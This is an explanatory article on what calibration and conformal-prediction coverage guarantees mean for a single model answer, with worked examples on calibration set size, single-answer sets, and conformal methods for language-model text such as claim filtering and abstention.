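# What calibration and coverage guarantees say about a single model answer

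## What the guarantees promise and what the user of one answer asks

Calibration and coverage guarantees are statistical statements about how often a predictive model is right. Such models range from classifiers that sort medical images to the language models behind chatbots, which write answers to almost any question. A developer tests the model on questions with known answers, uses the results to work out how far to trust its output, and publishes a rate, such as 90%. The rate applies over a long run of questions, but people mostly read one answer at a time and act on it.

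A patient with a rare disease might ask an online health service which painkiller she can safely use. The service names one drug, or sometimes two or three candidates, with the line "90% guaranteed" below. She wants to know whether this reply is right. The 90% may be mathematically sound but still be the rate of something else, which takes a few definitions to explain.

### Scores and sets

Developers offer two main kinds of guarantee. One attaches to each answer a *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the chance that the answer is right. Any model can produce such a number. Many classifiers end in a step that turns their raw outputs into positive numbers summing to one, which look like probabilities, but as Hullman, Wu and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), nothing in that step makes the numbers agree with reality. Scores that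 do agree with it are *calibrated*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the formal definition. Write f(X) for the score on question X, and let Y = 1 mean that the answer is right. Then f is perfectly calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

A model is perfectly calibrated if 20% of the answers it scores 0.2 are right, and likewise for every other score. A model that is right 90% of the time could meet this standard by giving every answer a score of 0.9, although the score would then be useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

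The second kind of guarantee puts a *prediction set*, a set of candidate answers, in place of the single answer. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the right one. The developer chooses an *error level* α, the miss rate to allow, and aims for

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y now stands for the right answer and C(X) for the set. With α = 0.1 the target is 90%. This is *marginal coverage*, an average over all questions and over the draw of the data that fixed the method's settings. *Conditional coverage* is the same probability among questions that share some feature or, at the extreme, for one exact input.

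*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that achieves marginal coverage with any model. It gives each candidate answer a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly the candidate fits the model's output, and returns the set of candidates whose scores fall within a threshold computed from labelled examples. Bad models produce large sets, which are less useful because even a set containing every possible answer would have perfect coverage.

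Calibrated probabilities and prediction sets give a decision-maker quite different information. Hullman and colleagues imagine a telehealth doctor looking at a patient's photograph of a skin condition. A calibrated probability for each diagnosis lets the doctor weigh risks. Even a moderate probability of a rare but deadly condition may justify sending the patient straight to a specialist. A prediction set narrows the list of possible diagnoses but doesn't show how credible each one is. If a set of three diagnoses has 90% coverage, that does not mean any one of the three has a 90% chance of being correct.

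### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Confidence scores are "calibrated" when they match observed frequencies. In conformal prediction, "calibration" is the step in which the developer runs the model on a *calibration set*, labelled examples kept out of training, and computes the threshold. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, explains that the name reflects how these examples make it possible to translate raw scores into a probability-type scale.

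A system can go through the calibration procedure that sets a coverage threshold without having calibrated scores. Suppose a developer keeps every candidate whose confidence score exceeds a threshold, and then halves all the scores. The computed threshold halves too, so the sets and their coverage stay the same. But if the scores were calibrated before, they no longer are. Developers who repair miscalibrated scores also hold back labelled data for the purpose and call it a calibration set. "We calibrated the model" could therefore describe either procedure, and a buyer should ask which one the developer used.

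Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes confidence, a quantity derived from the model, from validity, a property of the whole procedure under the conditions in which people use it. A language model can produce a very confident answer even when the procedure is not valid.

### What the probability counts

In this literature, the P in both definitions is a frequency. On the *frequentist* view, the probability of heads is one half because about half the tosses in a long series come up heads. A frequentist probability is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the series. According to Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), a 95% prediction region classically means that the method will be correct 95% of the time when applied to one independent dataset after another. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction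 Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) describes the same repeated procedure, with the data and the new case drawn afresh each round.

The cases also have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. If nine calibration questions and one new question are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the one the model handles worst, so the new question has a one in ten chance, ignoring ties. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw affects the next. Live traffic to a chatbot often is not exchangeable. Xie's reasons include users adapting to earlier replies and changes to the model and to the documents the system looks up.

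### Five readings of "90%"

Suppose 80% of the health service's questions are routine and 20% concern rare diseases. Its replies contain the right answer for 95% of the routine questions and 70% of the rare-disease ones. In 1,000 questions, that is 760 + 140 = 900 successes, so the service prints "90%" under every reply. A figure like this could be the success rate in at least five different series. Each row of the table holds fixed everything the rows above it do, plus something more.

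| The rate is taken over | What varies | What is newly fixed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calibrations | Calibration set, question, reply | The trained model and the method | At least 90%, by theorem |
| All questions, with this calibration | Question, reply | The calibration set and so the threshold | 90% |
| Questions of this kind | Question within the group, reply | The group | 70% for rare diseases |
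| Repeated runs on this exact question | The model's output, and sometimes the right answer | The wording of the question | Unknown |
| This one answer | Nothing | The reply and the truth | Right or wrong |

The theorem behind conformal prediction belongs to the first row. It describes a developer who collects a fresh calibration set, computes a new threshold, answers one new question, and then repeats the process from scratch. In at least 90% of such rounds, the prediction set contains the right answer. Hardly any real system works this way. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that a clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then uses the result on many patients. The nearest practical match is the on-line setting, in which the true answer arrives after each prediction and is added to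 the data before the next. Much of the theory was developed for that setting, as Vovk notes, but machine-learning applications mostly calibrate on a single batch.

The second row applies to everyone who uses the service after that one calibration, and the average over calibrations may be a poor guide to the coverage they get. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, explain that in the worst case, a 90% average could come from 100% coverage with nine in ten of the possible datasets and 0% with the rest. They proved that some forms of conformal prediction that use the same data for training and calibration cannot rule out roughly this outcome without further assumptions. The common form, which uses a separate calibration set, does better if that set is large enough. Kladny and colleagues tested this with a model that sorted images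 of colon tissue into nine types. With a 90% target and 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, that shortfall disappeared.

A large calibration set brings the second row close to the first but does nothing for the third. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, here 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, and many combinations of group rates produce the same total. The patient with the rare disease sees 90%, but the rate for questions like hers is 70%. If we take that rate as her chance of a correct answer, her chance of a miss is three times the 10% implied by the label. Users with routine questions also see 90%, although the rate for their questions is 95%. Of the 100 misses in 1,000 questions, 60 fall on the fifth of users who ask about rare diseases.

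Coverage for one group could be even worse without breaching the guarantee. If a group makes up a share w of the questions and all the misses fall in it, its coverage is 1 − α/w, or zero if w is no larger than α. Coverage for the rare-disease group could therefore be as low as 50% while overall coverage is 90%, and a group that sends 10% of the questions or fewer could have no coverage at all. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) describe a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could hold for 95% of patients on average and for none of those under 25, as long as older patients made up the difference. By the formula, the under-25s could then be at most 5% of the patients. They remark that a young patient gets no comfort from knowing that somebody else's prediction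 was very accurate. In Vovk's version, a 5% error rate is made up of 10% for men and 0% for women, and he expects both to object to the 5% figure.

A "kind" of question can be defined by the features of the input or by the true answer. The patient's question names her disease, so the service could in principle recognise her group and report 70%. Someone with the same disease but no diagnosis, who lists her symptoms and asks what is wrong, belongs to a group that only the right answer defines. Bian and Barber distinguish *object-conditional* coverage, which fixes the features of the input, from *label-conditional* coverage, which fixes the true answer. A developer can measure label-conditional coverage on past cases, but nobody can quote it to the undiagnosed patient as the rate for her group, because they would need to know her diagnosis to place her in that group.

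Calibrated confidence scores also fit in the third row. The group is then all the answers with the same score. If the service printed 0.95 on routine replies and 0.70 on rare-disease ones, and its single answers were right at those rates, its scores would be calibrated. They would also be calibrated if it printed 0.90 on everything, but then the group would be all the answers, and the second row would apply.

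The rows can also be combined. Vovk counts eight kinds of validity, depending on whether each of the calibration and training data, the input, and the true answer is held fixed. A published guarantee for a group often still averages over calibrations, whereas the patient is dealing with only one calibration.

In the fourth row, her question is asked repeatedly in the same words. The truth or the model's response might change between repetitions. In the blood-pressure case the truth varies, since two patients with the same age, history and symptoms can respond differently to a drug. A question about which painkiller is safe with a named disease may have only one right answer, and then the variation comes from the model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so Xie treats a response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on everything that came before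 it.

The 70% for rare-disease questions is an average over the group, so it does not determine this distribution. The service might succeed on each such question in 70% of runs, or it might always succeed on 70% of the questions and always fail on the other 30%, in which case asking again would not help the patient. A better method cannot simply supply the missing figure. Without assumptions about the data, no procedure can guarantee coverage at every exact input unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful, at least when inputs practically never repeat.

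Nothing varies in the last row. The patient has one reply, and the right answer is either in it or not, so the frequency is 0% or 100%, and she does not know which. Statisticians have long disputed whether some number in between is nevertheless the probability *for her*, and the theorem does not give that number. Yet Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that present conformal prediction as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. They compare this mistake to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians report around an estimate. The 95% is the method's success rate over repeated samples, but trained researchers regularly take it for the probability that the one interval they have contains the truth.

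## Computing a coverage guarantee and reading it for one calibration

The "90% guaranteed" under the health service's replies can come from a short calculation, usually *split conformal prediction*, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002 as "inductive conformal prediction". The developer splits the labelled data in two, trains the model on one part and keeps the other as the calibration set. The model doesn't change after that, so the method also works for a language model that the developer has bought and cannot retrain.

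Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because they come with a list of candidate answers. Free-text answers need extra steps.

### From labelled questions to a threshold

Suppose a model chooses among four options, A to D. The developer has n calibration questions and sets the error level α at 0.1.

1. For each calibration question, the developer takes the probability that the model gives to the right option and subtracts it from 1. The result is the nonconformity score. A right answer with probability 0.9 scores 0.1, and one with probability 0.05 scores 0.95.
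2. The developer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and computes a rank, k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
3. The kth smallest score becomes the threshold, q.
4. For a new question, the system scores all four options in the same way and returns every option with a score of q or less.

A developer who can see a language model's raw outputs can easily get the probabilities from them. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) gave each question to the language model Llama 2, took the values the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and rescaled them into probabilities that sum to one.

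With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model's probabilities for a new question are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the set contains only the first option. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05 give a set of two, and 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18 give a set of all four.

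### Why the set contains the right answer 90% of the time

Let S₁ to Sₙ be the scores of the right answers in the calibration set, and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the right answer to the new question. We don't know Sₙ₊₁ when the question arrives, because we don't know which option is right. But the prediction set contains the right answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than q, so we only need to work out how often that happens.

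If there are no ties and the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1).

The threshold comes from only n of these scores, but this makes no difference. If the new score is among the k smallest of the n + 1, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it is smaller than the kth smallest calibration score, which is q. Otherwise at least k calibration scores lie below it, and it is larger than q. So

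P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For n = 99 this is 90/100, exactly the target. The "+ 1" in the rank counts the new question along with the calibration questions, and it matters most when n is small. With ten calibration questions, the formula gives rank 10 and coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Using the ninth smallest score as the threshold would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%, even though 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it.

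Rounding up can push coverage slightly above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the excess is at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Ties can raise coverage further but never take it below 1 − α.

The only thing the proof assumes about the model is that it treats the new question like the others, so even a poor model reaches 90% coverage, though with large sets. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) gives results by exam subject for a language model of the time. At a 90% target, the sets for college chemistry contained 3.6 of the four options on average. A program that ignored the question and removed one option at random 40% of the time would match that average and also reach 90% coverage. The model did better on marketing questions, with 91% coverage from sets averaging 2.4 options.

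### The smallest usable calibration set

The rank k cannot exceed n, because there are only n scores to choose from. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration questions, a 95% target 19, a 99% target 99 and a 99.9% target 999. With fewer, the convention is to set the threshold to infinity, so the system returns every option for every question. Coverage is then 100%, but the sets are useless because they don't rule out any options.

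With the minimum number of calibration questions, the threshold is the worst score in the set. A developer with nine questions can truthfully claim 90% coverage, since 9/10 is the probability of coverage over the draw of those nine questions and the new one together. But the coverage users get from one calibration depends on a single score, the worst of the nine.

### The coverage that one calibration delivers

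Once the developer has calibrated, q is fixed. The coverage from then on is the share of all future questions whose right answers score q or less. It may be above or below 90%, and the developer doesn't know which.

The spread is simple to calculate for n = 10, where the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten calibration questions come from the 85% of questions whose right answers have the lowest scores. If the questions are drawn independently, this happens with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. So if many developers each calibrated on ten questions, their average coverage would be 91%, but about one in five would have a system with coverage below 85%.

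For other values of n, replace each score by its percentile, the share of all questions whose right answers score lower. If the scores are continuous, these percentiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1, however good or bad the model is. The coverage from one calibration is then the kth smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a known distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

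The Beta distribution's average is k/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee. Its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), so halving the spread takes about four times as many calibration questions. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, proves that when scores are tied, the chance of coverage falling below any given level is at most what the Beta distribution gives.

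These are the results for a 90% target:

| Calibration questions | Rank k | Average coverage | Chance that one calibration gives less than 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibrations exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 99 | 90 | 90.0% | 6.0% | 84.7% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | under 0.001% | 88.4% |

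The colon-tissue experiment by Kladny and colleagues closely matches the theory. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, drew many small calibration sets from one part of the remaining images, and measured each calibration's coverage on the other part. With 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the theoretical 19.7%. Some still fell below 85% with 50 images, but none did with 200, where the theoretical figure is 1.5%. Average coverage stayed above 90% throughout, so reporting only the average would have hidden the shortfalls.

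Larger benchmarks show the same thing. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, ran split conformal prediction on 11 image datasets, 50 times each with different calibration images. With a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.7%, but only 77% of the runs reached 89.5% or more, partly because the labelled images had to be split between adapting the model and setting the threshold. *Full conformal prediction* avoids this split by refitting the model for every candidate answer for every new image. They estimated that this would take about 500 seconds per image with standard training on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They cut this to 30 milliseconds by using a faster fitting method and discarding unlikely categories first. With their method, coverage varied less from run to run, and 82% of runs reached 89.5%. But the fitting method is an approximation,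 so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that testing a system on fresh questions adds noise of its own. A small test may therefore fail to reveal an unlucky calibration. With 99 calibration questions, true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage measured on 100 test questions has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A result of 86% could mean that the threshold is too low, or that the test questions happened to be hard. A much larger test set would show which, but the developer could also have used those questions for calibration.

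The Beta distribution also requires the questions to be independent draws from one population, whereas the rank argument for the marginal guarantee only requires them to be exchangeable. Suppose a developer has a pool of exactly 100 questions and draws 99 at random for calibration. The last question is exchangeable with the others, so the 90% guarantee holds for it. But once the 99 are drawn, the remaining question's answer is either in the prediction set or not. Coverage given that calibration set is therefore 0% or 100%, and doesn't follow the Beta distribution for n = 99.

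### Making the level hold for most calibrations

A developer who calibrates once would rather have a guarantee that the calibration had only a 5% chance of giving coverage below 90%. This guarantee has two parameters, the miss rate (here 10%) and the chance δ of a bad calibration (here 5%). Statisticians call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

Vovk showed that split conformal prediction already satisfies a guarantee of this kind. For independent data, any model and any distribution, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the calibration leads to a miss rate of no more than

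α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 200, the square root is 0.087, so the developer can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 81.3%. The table above gives a higher figure for the same case, 86.4%, because the square root comes from a general-purpose inequality. Vovk also gives a sharper version that uses the binomial distribution directly. Coverage is too low only when the calibration set contains too few hard questions. For n = 99, coverage is below 85% exactly when nine or fewer calibration questions came from the hardest 15% of all questions. Under the binomial formula, the probability of that is 6.0%, as in the table.

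To be more confident that coverage is at least 90%, the developer can use a higher score as the threshold. With 99 questions, the usual threshold is the 90th smallest score, and 46% of calibrations then give coverage below 90%. With the 95th smallest score, only 2.5% do, but the sets are larger because average coverage rises to 95%.

Requiring 95% confidence also raises the minimum number of calibration questions. Even if the developer uses the largest calibration score as the threshold, coverage will be below 90% whenever all n questions come from the easiest 90%, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. Keeping that probability under 5% requires at least 29 questions, compared with 9 for the marginal guarantee. Vovk's simpler formula requires about 150. Developers can do the exact calculation for any coverage level and confidence level. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability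 Analysis* (2026) uses it to decide how much data is needed to predict which states a physical system could reach.

This mathematics is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman traces it to work on "tolerance regions" that Samuel Wilks began in 1941, which used the ranks of past measurements to find a range containing, say, 90% of a population with 95% confidence. Split conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to nonconformity scores. Hulsman also shows that a newer method, upper confidence bound calibration, gives the same threshold when the error to control is leaving out the right answer. The newer method can also control other kinds of loss.

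Kladny and colleagues argue that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large calibration sets, which medicine often cannot supply. The size needed depends on how far below the nominal coverage a clinic is willing to go. If the nominal coverage is 90%, the clinic needs about 200 cases to be 95% confident that the actual coverage is at least 86%, and about 2,500 to be equally confident of at least 89%. It can reach 89% with fewer cases if it uses a stricter rank and accepts larger prediction sets. Collecting 2,500 cases is difficult for a rare disease, but not for a common condition with years of records.

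For the patient, this is still an overall rate. Vovk compares the bound with the usual method of counting a model's errors on held-out questions and putting a margin around the result. The two formulas are almost the same, and he notes that neither is conditional on the example.

### Why a one-answer set is not "90% sure"

Users will probably find a prediction set most convincing when it contains only one answer. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes single-answer sets as often the most desirable outcome and offers a method that produces them more often. A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over sets of every size, so it does not mean that the answer in a single-answer set has a 90% chance of being right.

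Suppose the health service answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a drug is safe for a patient, with 90% coverage. It returns one answer for 600 of them and both "yes" and "no" for the other 400.

| Set returned | Questions | Misses | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 600 | 100 | 83% |
| Both answers | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| All sets | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all 100 misses fall among the 600 one-answer sets. These are the sets people would act on, and 500 of the 600, or 83%, are right. The two-answer sets, which don't help anyone choose, raise the overall coverage to 90%.

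Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the general formula for questions with two possible answers. A set can also be empty, if neither answer scores well enough, and an empty set always misses. Every miss is therefore either an empty set or a wrong one-answer set, which leads to

error rate of one-answer sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-answer sets.

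In the example this is (0.1 − 0)/0.6, or 16.7%.

Empty sets can make one-answer sets right more than 90% of the time. If the model is very accurate, the 90% threshold may be so strict that for some questions no answer meets it. Suppose 920 of the 1,000 questions get one answer and 80 get none. The empty sets account for 80 of the 100 misses, so only 20 of the single answers are wrong and 98% are right. Single answers with the same "90%" label can therefore be right 83% or 98% of the time.

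With more than two options, the formula doesn't give an exact figure, because sets of two or three answers can also miss the right one. If there are no empty sets and 60% of sets contain one answer, those answers could be right anywhere from 83% to 100% of the time. The lower figure is the previous section's worst case for a group, 1 − α/w, where the group is the questions with one-answer sets. In the experiments by Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 64% of the split conformal sets contained one answer. The averages alone don't show which sets missed, but if all the misses had been in one-answer sets, about 85% of those answers would have been right.

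Some software reports a "confidence" for each answer, which can be misread in the same way. In conformal prediction, this word can mean the highest target coverage at which the set still contains only one answer. With a 97% target, the set excludes the right answer for at most 3% of all questions. But if only one question in ten reaches 97% confidence, all of those misses could fall within that tenth, and up to 30% of its answers would be wrong.

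In the two-answer case, a developer can estimate the error rate of single answers without new labels by running the system on a large batch of questions, counting the one-answer and empty sets, and putting their shares into the formula. But Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues warn that the formula is exact only in the on-line setting, where each true answer is added to the data before the next prediction. After a single calibration, the formula needs the true miss rate in place of α, and the developer doesn't know that rate. The researchers found that earlier papers had overlooked this correction or used other incorrect formulas.

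The correction can be large when the calibration set is small. With 99 calibration questions, there is a 6% chance that coverage is below 85%. At 85%, the 1,000 yes-or-no questions would produce 150 misses instead of 100. If the service still returned 600 single answers labeled 90%, 450 of them, or 75%, would be right.

Lowering α doesn't always solve the problem, because it also changes the number of single answers. Suppose the developer cuts α to 0.06, hoping for 60 errors in 600 single answers. The threshold rises, more questions get both answers, and perhaps only 500 single answers remain. The error rate is then 60/500, or 12%, down from 16.7% but still above 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend plotting the error rate of single answers against the share of questions left without one, and choosing α from the curve. There may be no good choice. On a small dataset about chemicals,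 with a simple model that compared each case with its nearest neighbour, no value of α gave a single answer to more than about 40% of the cases.

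## Guarantees for free-text answers

Split conformal prediction scores every candidate answer and keeps those within a threshold. That is easy with four options, but the patient asking about painkillers gets a written reply. Quach, Fisch and colleagues point out in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) that the number of possible texts is unlimited and that a developer can explore them only by drawing samples from the model. It is also harder to judge which texts are right. "Drug A is safe for you" and "You can safely take drug A" mean the same thing, while "Drug A is unsafe for you" means the opposite but differs from the first by only two letters.

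The developer therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a text is acceptable. Quach and colleagues used a different rule for each task. A computer-written chest X-ray report passed if a separate program assigned it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. A news summary passed if its wording overlapped enough with a human summary, and a trivia answer had to match the reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. Each guarantee below depends on such a rule. A rule that errs only by rejecting acceptable texts only makes the method more cautious, but one that accepts unacceptable texts can make the guarantee false.

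### Sampling until one answer should be right

Quach and colleagues build a set of answers by asking the model the same question repeatedly:

1. The system draws a new answer from the model.
2. It discards the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the answer.
3. It estimates how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer. If the estimate is high enough, or the system has reached its sampling limit, it stops and returns the set. Otherwise it draws again.

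Suppose each draw independently had the same known chance p of being acceptable. To keep the chance of drawing no acceptable answer to at most ε, the system would need log ε / log(1 − p) draws, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, that is 4 draws if p is 50% and 11 if p is 20%. In practice, p is unknown and differs between questions, so the developer has to calibrate the three thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping.

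The developer does this by trying many combinations of thresholds on the calibration questions and counting each combination's misses, which are sets with no acceptable answer. A combination passes only if so few misses would be unlikely for a system whose true miss rate was above ε. With 100 calibration questions, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of passing a bad combination, a single combination can miss at most four times. If the true miss rate were 10%, four or fewer misses would occur only 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a stricter standard, because one of them might pass by luck. The resulting guarantee has two parts, like those in the previous section: with 95% confidence in the calibration, at least 90% of the sets contain an acceptable answer.

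In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average miss rate never exceeded the target. But a user who receives three answers still doesn't know which one is acceptable. If two answers recommend drug A and one warns against it, the patient can't tell from a 90% guarantee for the set whether to take it.

### Removing claims until the rest should be true

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single text and makes it more likely to be true by shortening it. In the paper's example, the full answer to where Abraham Lincoln was born is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, and "Kentucky" is also true because it follows from the full answer. Any reply can represent the set of all statements that would make it true, and a vaguer reply represents a larger set. The reply is true exactly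 when its set contains the truth, so a coverage guarantee for the set is also a guarantee that the reply is true.

A language model first splits each answer into separate claims, and a scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim. A person marks the claims in each calibration answer true or false, and the answer's nonconformity score is the rating of its highest-rated false claim. The threshold is the nonconformity score with the usual rank, ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For each new answer, the system deletes every claim rated at or below the threshold and joins the rest.

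Suppose the developer has nine calibration answers and wants 80% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. The highest-rated false claims score 0, 0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, where 0 means that the answer had no false claims. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.55. The patient's answer then contains four claims:

| Claim | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A relieves pain | 0.95 | Kept |
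| Adults can take up to four tablets a day | 0.70 | Kept |
| Drug A is safe with your disease | 0.50 | Deleted |
| Drug A works within ten minutes | 0.20 | Deleted |

The filtered answer contains a false claim only if a false claim scored above 0.55, which happens for at most 20% of answers. But the filter has deleted the one claim that the patient asked about, which might have been true.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked each claim themselves. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully true answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting only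 about 10% of the claims. Averaged over many random splits of the data, the share of fully true answers was close to its target. Its standard deviation across splits was about 9 points, as expected with only 25 answers for calibration.

One of the mathematics problems asked for the sum of three powers of the imaginary unit i. GPT-4 got one power wrong and so gave the wrong total, 3i. The filter removed both errors, leaving two correct steps but no total. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the method counts an output as factual if each claim in it follows from the truth, even if the output doesn't answer the question.

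The 80% is also an average over all questions, although later versions of the filter aim at separate guarantees for different kinds of prompt.

### Empty answers and planted errors

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so the filter can meet any target by deleting every claim. If half the filtered answers are empty, an 80% guarantee allows 40% of the non-empty answers to contain a false claim.

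*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model relevant documents to draw on when it answers. The researchers assumed perfect retrieval, so every question came with a text containing the information needed to answer it. They used biographies, for which the text was the person's Wikipedia page, along with about 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 search questions. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, split the answers into claims and judged whether each was true. For scoring the claims, the researchers compared 13 open language models, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, with two specialised models trained only to judge whether one text supports another.

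The usual measure of success, the share of outputs with no false claims, counts empty outputs as successes. Chen and colleagues added measures that don't:

- the share of outputs that still contain at least one claim
- the share of those non-empty outputs that contain no false claims
- the share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question
- the same share among questions whose unfiltered answer was already sufficient, which separates the filter's failures from the model's.

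The tested targets ranged from 75% to 95%. At the highest targets, every scoring method deleted many true claims, and many outputs were empty even though the model had the information it needed. A larger scoring model did not reliably help. Within one family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers as well as one with 32 billion. On biographies, a specialised model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the general language models using a small fraction of the computation.

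The researchers then broke the assumption that calibration answers and new answers are exchangeable. In one test, they set the threshold using 50 calibration examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 data and applied it to answers by smaller open models. The share of outputs with no false claims could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large for mathematics. The assumption held again when the 50 calibration examples came from the same model as the new answers. Some of the specialised scorers seemed to withstand the mismatch on one model's answers, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they failed on another model's answers.

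In a second test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote these "distractors" and rewrote any that it did not classify as something it might have generated. At the 10% rate, an answer with ten true claims gets one planted error, and the whole answer fails if the filter misses it. The share of outputs with no false claims fell sharply as the rate rose, and for mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. Raising the target increased the share again in some cases, but the filter then removed most of the true claims.

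Planting distractors in the calibration answers too did not solve the problem. With 25% distractors in the new answers, calibrating on answers with 10% left the results far below target. Calibrating on answers with 25% restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty, because the scorers could not separate the planted claims from true ones and the threshold had to rise above the scores of both. A developer would also have to know the rate of such errors in advance. The test shows how the filter fails on deliberately convincing errors, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

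### Withholding answers that are too uncertain

Another approach, called abstention, leaves the answer unchanged. The system computes an uncertainty score for each answer and withholds the answer if the score is above a threshold. The developer must choose a threshold that keeps the error rate low *among the answers shown*.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting errors. For each possible threshold, it takes the calibration answers the system would have shown, counts the wrong ones, and computes an upper bound on the true error rate at a chosen confidence level. It then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

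Suppose the health service has 500 calibration questions and wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of the answers it shows are wrong. If it showed the 300 answers with the lowest uncertainty and 21 were wrong, the observed error rate would be 7% and the upper bound 9.9%. If it showed 400 and 36 were wrong, the observed rate would be 9%, still under the limit, but the upper bound would be 11.7%. So it shows about 300 and withholds the rest. The minimum of 29 from the previous section also applies here, so a threshold that lets through fewer calibration answers can't qualify, even if they are all correct.

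Trying many thresholds again creates a risk that one passes by chance. Wang and colleagues avoid a stricter test by relying on the error rate rising as the threshold loosens, which they say is typical, so the guarantee is less secure if the uncertainty score ranks answers poorly. In their experiments with ten models on three question-answering datasets, error rates stayed within the chosen limits, and the method kept more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method.

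*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) includes a proof of the same kind of guarantee using a different method. The method multiplies the scores for successive parts of an output and accepts the output if the product is at least 1 − α. With a 90% target, an output with five parts scoring 0.98 each would pass (the product is 0.904), but one with six would not. The guarantee depends on the scores being accurate. If the product is the true chance that the whole output is correct, at least 1 − α of the accepted outputs will be correct.

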